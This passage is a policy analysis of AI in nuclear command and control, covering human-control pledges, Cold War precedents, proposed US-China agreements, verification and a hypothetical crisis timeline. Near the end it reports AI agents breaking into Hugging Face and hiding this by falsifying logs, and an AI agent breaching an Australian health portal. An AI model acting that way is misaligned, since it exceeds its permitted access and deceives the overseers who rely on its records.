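Governments have argued about a similar question for more than ten years in talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the progress of these talks. Some states want "meaningful human control", which implies that a person is constantly analysing and deciding. Others think the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. In 2025, support grew for a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States accepted this as useful guidance but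 not as an existing legal requirement, while Austria and Pakistan argued that the law already implies it.

India and Israel raised the question of whether people must exercise control when they design a system, when they deploy it, or each time they use it. The question applies directly to nuclear warning. A government could reasonably claim that its missile filter was under human control because engineers chose the settings and a general approved them. A critic could also reasonably reply that nobody controlled the filter when it dismissed a real missile.

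The talks on autonomous weapons cannot settle the question of human control over nuclear forces. They mainly concern whether attacks comply with the laws of war, such as whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, but the danger of a warning system is that it leads a person to order an attack. The phrase "context-appropriate" would also leave the hardest question open. With seven minutes to decide, one government might say that a quick glance at a screen is all the context allows, while another might say that nobody can exercise control in seven minutes and that the deadline must be removed.

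Oversight is no clearer than control. The General Assembly demanded both but did not say who should do the overseeing. The overseer might be an officer watching the software, a legislature asking questions or an outside auditor. Mennesson and Harjani add that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for systems that governments keep secret.

### What follows from a breach?

Breaking these commitments has no automatic consequence. The General Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are not legally binding, and the leaders' statements set up no inspections. Section 1638 is the only commitment here that a legislature has made law. It sets no penalty, but Congress could hold hearings or withhold money if it thought the Pentagon was ignoring the policy.

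Other governments would probably not notice a breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer checks a program's output or just clicks to accept it. Even a spy's report of an automatic launch system might be inconclusive, because the accused government could say that a person was able to switch it off. With no agreed definition of human control, that might count.

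This limits how much the promises can reassure a rival. In a crisis, a Chinese general might fear that the United States had connected its sensors to its missiles. The 2024 pledge would be some evidence against that, since a president who broke it would look dishonest if the truth came out. But a government that had secretly automated its forces might well make the same promise, so the pledge could do little to change the general's mind.

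### A useful floor, or a ban on what nobody wanted?

Supporters see the pledges as a minimum that governments can build on. Mennesson and Harjani argue that resolution 80/23 created some expectations of responsible conduct in a secretive field and gave all states, including those without nuclear weapons, a place to discuss it. Australia called the resolution a "demand signal" to the nuclear powers. Writing for disarmament campaigners in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, Bjertén and Varella (2025) consider it an important step and think the opposition of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies "signals grave danger". That warning seems too strong, because several of those states restated their support for human control at the time.

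A public pledge can also help officials argue against a proposal inside their own government. When Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated American response system in 2019, an official who opposed it could argue that it was dangerous. Today the official could add that it would break a promise to two allies and to China.

Sceptics argue that most of the promises require governments to give up nothing. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. If so, a pledge not to do so forbids something nobody intended, while governments can continue to use AI where they do want it, in warning, intelligence and planning. The record so far supports this view, since no government is known to have cancelled or changed a system because of one of these pledges. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution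 as a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with its Perimeter system, but left the final step to an officer. A pledge of human control would restrict a government that wanted to remove that officer. Russia, which inherited the system and has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, has joined none of the pledges described here. Neither have Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which leaves four of the nine nuclear-armed states outside them.

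For the five governments that have promised human control, the launch decision is probably the task AI is least likely to take over. The word "informing" in the Western pledge has more practical value, because it covers work that software already does. To put it into practice, the three governments that made the pledge would have to say which actions they consider critical and what a person must do at each one. The General Assembly made a similar request when it urged nuclear-weapon states to put their policies into operation and report on how they do so. The United States could begin by saying whether operators see the signals that its current missile-warning software rejects.

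## What could rivals agree on without banning the technology?

Rival governments could agree not to use AI in certain ways, such as to attack each other's nuclear command systems. They could also agree to answer each other quickly when something alarming and unexplained happens. Agreements to communicate are easier to check than limits on how AI is used, because a government knows whether anyone answered its message, and they would probably help more in the hours after a forgery or a cyber intrusion. No agreement would help much in the last few minutes before a president has to decide whether to launch.

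### Why a ban would probably fail

Hospitals use software to find tumours in scans, and armed forces can use much the same methods to find a missile's exhaust in a satellite image. A treaty could not ban such software without closing down a civilian industry, so it would have to forbid installing it on particular military computers. Outsiders could not check this the way they check missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because technicians could delete the software before an inspection and reinstall it the next day.

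A ban on AI in NC3 would also give up some benefits. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, finds that AI is most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight built in. Checking NORAD's outgoing messages against its sensor data would be such a task, and a ban would forbid it along with software that recommends nuclear strikes.

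The best argument for a complete ban is its clarity. "No machine learning anywhere in NC3" leaves less room for excuses than "no dangerous machine learning", and it would prevent a harmless tool from gradually being used for more sensitive work. But a government that kept such a promise would lose the benefits while a cheating rival enjoyed them, and neither could tell whether the other was cheating. The ban would also not cover the ordinary intelligence software that shapes what a president believes before any warning arrives.

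Rivals could agree to limit how they use a technology without banning it. For example, two countries that both have software for breaking into networks could promise not to use it on each other's missile-warning stations. The victim of a forbidden attack may also find evidence of it, whereas a banned program on a rival's computer leaves no trace outside.

The most prominent recent appeal, the Rome Declaration, seeks a partial ban. A conference at the Vatican adopted it in July 2026, and it was published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). More than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The declaration calls for a treaty prohibiting "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence"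 into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also asks governments to hold fail-safe reviews, give leaders longer to decide, improve crisis communications and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications systems.

The word "reckless" leaves room for careful uses, but the declaration does not define it, and every government will think its own uses are careful. The declaration also warns that information warfare destroys the shared facts that peace depends on, but it proposes no rule against forging a leader's speech. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, calls the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on what governments do next.

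### What four Cold War agreements got right

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their missiles and warships throughout the Cold War but agreed on some rules for handling them. Four of those agreements are useful models.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final concession over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried text, although films show it as a red telephone. Teleprinters typed each message in the sender's language and the recipient's staff translated it. This gave leaders time to think, gave both sides an exact record, and meant nobody had to guess a mood from a tone of voice. Today a text line also prevents the use of cloned voices, although anyone can type a false message. To guard against impostors, the hotline used a dedicated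 circuit and encryption keys that each government delivered through its embassy.

Operators tested the hotline every hour, so it was working when leaders needed it. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area. Soviet forces might have detected the aircraft anyway, but they could not have learned their purpose by watching them.

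The 1971 accidents agreement comes closest to addressing the problems that AI raises. Each government promised to notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or if it found signs of interference with that system or its communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The rule applies whatever the cause of the interference, so it would cover a cyberattack by an AI program as well as a jammed radar. Its weakness is that each government decides for itself whether there is a risk of nuclear war.

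The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 limited behaviour without limiting equipment. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to signal their manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting in the early 1980s, when most other contacts had broken down. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

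Later that year the two governments agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch area and the expected landing area of the warhead. Satellites detect such launches, so a missing notice is obvious. The practice has outlasted better-known treaties. In 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, it said it would keep sending launch notices. But a notice only helps if it reaches the radar crew. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch, but the Russian crew apparently never heard about it.

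These rules worked because officers could recognise the acts they described, and because both countries wanted to avoid accidents. Such rules suit software less well because it is harder to tell who is responsible. A warship's flag identifies its country, but a cyberattack or a forged video may come from a government, a company's runaway program or a teenager. The nearest AI equivalent of a missing launch notice would be one government discovering an accident that the other had not reported.

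### Seven possible agreements

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the US and Chinese governments in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that has run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that they want red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for military AI incidents. The table compares these ideas with others from the debate. Some of the objections in the last column are predictions, because governments have not taken a public position on most of the measures.

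| Measure | What it would forbid or require | How a breach would show | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-initiated attack on another state's NC3 | A person must order any such attack | The victim may find the intrusion, but not who or what started it | Cyber commands that want to act at machine speed |
| No forging of leaders' voices or nuclear warnings | Governments must not make or knowingly spread such fakes | The fake is public, but its maker is usually hidden | Intelligence services |
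| Authenticated crisis line | Both sides staff, test and answer a secure text link | Nobody answers | Officials who may not speak before their leaders decide |
| Channel for AI incidents | Each side reports serious accidents involving its AI | The other side discovers an incident that nobody reported | Companies and agencies with secrets to protect |
| Shared definition of human control | Both say what a person must do, and at which step | Rarely, unless someone leaks it | Governments that find vagueness convenient |
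| Exchanges on testing | Specialists compare how they test AI for nuclear uses | Meetings stop or become empty | Agencies afraid of revealing weaknesses |
| Agreed firebreaks | A separate human decision before software can change nuclear readiness | After an accident or a leak | Planners who want faster responses |

### Attacks on nuclear command systems

Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its most important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered. Jiang wants a red line against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. The leaders may have already accepted something similar at the November summit. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC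 they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

The rule would still allow a general to order the same attack, and a Chinese officer who finds hostile code in a missile-warning computer will be just as frightened whether a person or a program put it there. The rule would mainly help afterwards, because a government that has kept such decisions with people can quickly find out whether anyone gave the order, while one that lets software choose its own targets might not know.

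A promise not to attack NC3 at all would do more to prevent a misjudgement. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposed part of this: a commitment not to attack AI systems inside each other's NC3, including by corrupting their data. He mentions one likely American objection. The United States has worked for years on "left of launch" operations, which could include disabling an enemy's missiles by attacking their command systems. Its planners would be reluctant to give that up, especially if they saw it as the best defence against North Korea, though a promise made only to China would still allow such operations against North Korea.

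The two governments would also have to agree on what NC3 includes. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that in China the term refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to directing nuclear forces. Some of that infrastructure also serves conventional forces or civilians. Jiang suggests discussing how to tell such sites apart so that nobody attacks them by mistake.

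In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar list of command sites would be more sensitive, because it would tell an enemy what to hit if the promise were broken. Governments could start by listing sites that are already widely known, such as large warning radars and the ground stations of early-warning satellites.

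Even a clear promise would be hard to monitor, because the victim would see an intrusion but not its purpose. The intruder could be spying or preparing an attack that may never be carried out, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how difficult it is to distinguish the two. Governments are unlikely to promise not to spy on nuclear forces, partly because spying can reassure them. They could instead promise not to alter data or leave behind anything that can disable a system. The victim's engineers would at least have some chance of telling whether an intruder had broken that promise.

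Levite, Zhao and colleagues examined cyber threats to nuclear command in a 2021 joint Chinese-American report. Jiang writes that experts in the unofficial talks raised the same danger, but with no visible effect on policy.

### A rule against forgeries

A rule against forging nuclear threats would have to be very narrow. Governments could promise not to fabricate the voice or image of another country's leader or military commander speaking about nuclear weapons, fake a missile alert, or knowingly spread such fakes. No government appears to have proposed this. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* comes closest. In 2024 it urged the United States and China to set early guidelines for AI-generated media in political processes. That is a different problem, though rules for elections and nuclear crises might need similar wording.

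Rivals could agree not to forge leaders' statements about nuclear weapons, and such a narrow rule would leave camouflage, decoy ships and most propaganda alone. Deception is ordinary statecraft. Armies build decoys, spies use false names, and governments lie about their plans. The law of war accepts much of this, but it forbids soldiers from pretending to surrender in order to attack, partly because nobody would then dare to accept a real surrender. Similarly, once governments forge leaders' statements about nuclear weapons, real reassurances become hard to trust, and leaders lose a way to calm a crisis.

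More seriously, most of the people who might break the rule would never sign it. A prisoner with a mobile phone reportedly made the hoax call that put Pakistan's air force on alert in 2008. A government could also pay somebody else to make a fake and then deny involvement. The promise to stop spreading a known fake would probably be more useful than the promise not to make one, since outsiders can see what a state broadcaster shows. For example, China would visibly breach it if its state television repeated a forged American threat for hours after Washington had exposed it.

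### Who answers the line?

Washington and Beijing have made the most progress on a way to report AI incidents. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue about AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The Chinese statement gave few details.

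Neither announcement explained what counts as an incident. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. As of 17 November, there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the channel covers only a country's own models, it might not cover a fake speech that private forgers made with freely available software.

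The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had accidents in mind, such as an AI program that breaks into foreign websites or shuts down a hospital. Sisson told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies do not always report quickly enough for a warning to be useful in a crisis. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

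The threshold matters because duty officers who received ten notices a day about minor failures would stop reading them carefully. A simple rule would be to report any AI incident that the other country might reasonably mistake for an attack. Jiang's proposed military hotline would serve this purpose. He worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other might see the response as an attack and retaliate. Officers could at least use the hotline to say that the activity was unauthorised or still unexplained.

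Sceptics reply that China does not answer calls, a problem that better equipment would not solve. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, doubts the value of the existing military line because Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon in February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer.

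Some of the difficulty might disappear if the first reply required no political decision. The two governments could agree in advance that a duty officer must acknowledge a message within ten minutes and may choose from a few approved sentences, such as "We have received your message and are checking." Regular tests, like the hourly ones on the 1963 line, would show whether officers did this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis. Their institute is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in extreme conditions. Jiang recommends it for cases such as a cyberattack that cuts ordinary communications.

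A reply is much more convincing if the other side can check part of it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that an intrusion is the start of an American attack, and Washington denies it. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would do so 90% of the time, the denial lowers the chance only to 47%. Now suppose Washington also names the program that went wrong and shuts it down while Chinese engineers watch its activity stop. If an innocent government would always do this but one preparing an attack would do it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a crisis line should carry technical information as well as statements from leaders.

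### Definitions, tests and firebreaks

Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Hardly any government disputes the principle of human control. Even Russia, which has joined none of the joint pledges, told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

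The two governments might take years to agree on a definition, and it could still be vague. They could get further by each describing what an officer would do if software reported a missile that radar had not yet detected, or if a program marked a satellite track as false. The answers would show where their understandings differ. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives a reason to expect this looser approach to work. It describes the 2024 pledge on human control as something each side already wanted to do for its own reasons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

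Exchanges on testing could follow the same pattern. Jiang suggests discussing how to test AI in weapons, how to build parallel systems so that one failure does not disable everything, and how to switch a system off. Specialists could share methods without sharing results; an American engineer, for example, might explain how to plant errors in a drill without revealing how many the crew missed. China could still learn something about how American crews work, and the Pentagon might fear helping a competitor build better weapons. But a false alarm in either country endangers both, so each has some interest in making the other's warning system more reliable.

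Kimball proposes more specific firebreaks than most writers. He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war. The separation should be fairly easy to accept, since no nuclear-armed state is known to connect the two. The rule on targets would meet more resistance. Christopher Ford argues that AI could help a president design a less destructive strike, and the United States has used AI to help plan conventional attacks. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts, which would at least give diplomats specific questions to ask.

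Jiang also suggests a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. This would be easier to observe, and it could begin with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and spread later. Russia would probably refuse to join, because it has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

### What can anyone verify?

Inspectors cannot settle whether a country keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons. Saltini finds no simple way to verify such a claim, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Even if inspectors watched an officer reject a machine's advice in a demonstration, they would not know whether the officer would do the same when missiles appeared to be on the way.

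Agreements about actions that a rival can observe can work even between countries that distrust each other. Satellites can detect missile launches, dispersed launchers and bombers taking off, and a government knows whether its messages are answered. For example, a promise to keep the alert level of bombers unchanged during an unverified cyber incident would be easier to check than any promise about software.

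Rivals can make other promises but cannot verify each other's compliance. These promises cover human control, firebreaks, the uses of AI inside a command centre and the amount of testing. No government should change its own forces because of a rival's declaration on these matters. Jiang admits that his proposals fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances, but argues that doing nothing would make the situation worse.

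Evidence about a cyber intrusion or a forgery mostly emerges after the incident. Engineers can study the hostile code, compare network records and perhaps trace a fake to the people who first posted it. But records are only persuasive if nobody could have rewritten them. To show that their records are unaltered, governments could exchange a short digital fingerprint of certain records every hour. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but if a government later disclosed the records for one hour, its rival could check them against the fingerprint for that hour.

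This would show that nobody had altered the records after the exchange, but not that they were accurate or complete when exchanged. AI makes false records a real concern. VOA mentions a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Records of an AI program's activity should therefore come from a separate system that the program cannot change.

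### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that American officials have rejected a global regime for governing AI, and that in May 2026 there was "almost no support" among US policymakers even for formal talks with China on the subject (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Before the September summit, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

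Beijing also distrusts Washington's motives. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, the Los Angeles Times reports. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that the Chinese see any American proposal for limits as a trap. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that China may see such deals as a covert way to contain it, and seems to prefer catching up in nuclear weapons to negotiating from a weaker position.

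These objections are much stronger against a treaty that limits AI than against a message line. Trump agreed to the incident channel in the same month that he said he wanted to leave AI alone, apparently seeing no contradiction. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains why there may be none. The channel and the dialogue do not restrict innovation or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. That makes them weak but also acceptable to governments that would reject anything stronger.

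Agreements between Washington and Beijing would not protect India and Pakistan, where false stories have already circulated during fighting. Jiang proposes that China talk to Pakistan and the United States to India, and that both offer training and technical help. Neither India nor Pakistan would take instructions from a larger power, but they already exchange lists of nuclear installations, which suggests that they can keep up a technical routine even when political relations are terrible.

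### One crisis from beginning to end

Suppose American and Chinese ships are exercising near each other in the South China Sea. A deepfake made by a private group appears to show the American president telling officers that China's missiles "will not be a problem after tonight". Forty minutes after the video comes out, a Chinese missile-warning station stops receiving data from one satellite, and engineers find American code on the station's computers. An American program that searches for hackers had followed one into the Chinese network without permission and accidentally damaged the connection.

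Chinese leaders would know none of this. They would see a threat and then find themselves partly blinded, which is roughly what they would expect before a first strike.

| Time | Event | What could help | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Engineers write the American program's rules | A ban on AI-initiated attacks on NC3 leads them to block it from such networks | The program does not recognise the network |
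| 20:00 | The forged speech appears | China promises not to broadcast known fakes | Nobody has yet shown that it is fake |
| 20:15 | Washington denies the speech | The crisis line carries an authenticated text | Chinese officers wait for instructions |
| 20:40 | The warning station loses data | A duty to report interference, like the one in the 1971 agreement | China does not want to admit that it is partly blind |
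| 22:00 | An American agency finds its program's mistake | The incident channel explains it and gives technical details | The agency keeps the mistake secret |
| 22:30 | A Chinese radar falsely reports a missile | A firebreak stops software from raising nuclear readiness | A frightened officer raises it anyway |
| The next day | Both sides investigate | Exchanged fingerprints show that nobody rewrote the records | The records were incomplete |

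Of these measures, only the rule on AI-initiated attacks might have prevented the intrusion. It would have done so by changing the instructions that American engineers gave their software months earlier, even though no inspector could have read those instructions. The rule against forgeries would not have stopped the video, because its makers belonged to no government.

The crisis line could help within minutes of the speech, but the denial alone would do little to reassure Beijing. Washington would do better to add facts that Chinese satellites could check, such as the location of bombers still parked at their bases. The hardest step would come at 20:40, because a government that fears an attack has a strong reason to conceal damage to its warning system. Beijing could avoid saying what had stopped working and ask, for example, whether any American program was active in Chinese military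 networks.

Suppose the speech and the lost data had led Chinese officers to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, and the American explanation at 22:00 then lowered their estimate to 1 in 1,000. If the radar was as good as the sensor in the earlier example, its false alarm half an hour later would imply a 9% chance of a real attack instead of 50%. That would give the officers a much better reason to wait for a reading from another sensor. If the American agency had taken until 22:40 to admit its mistake, the officers would have had to judge the alarm without knowing about the mistake.
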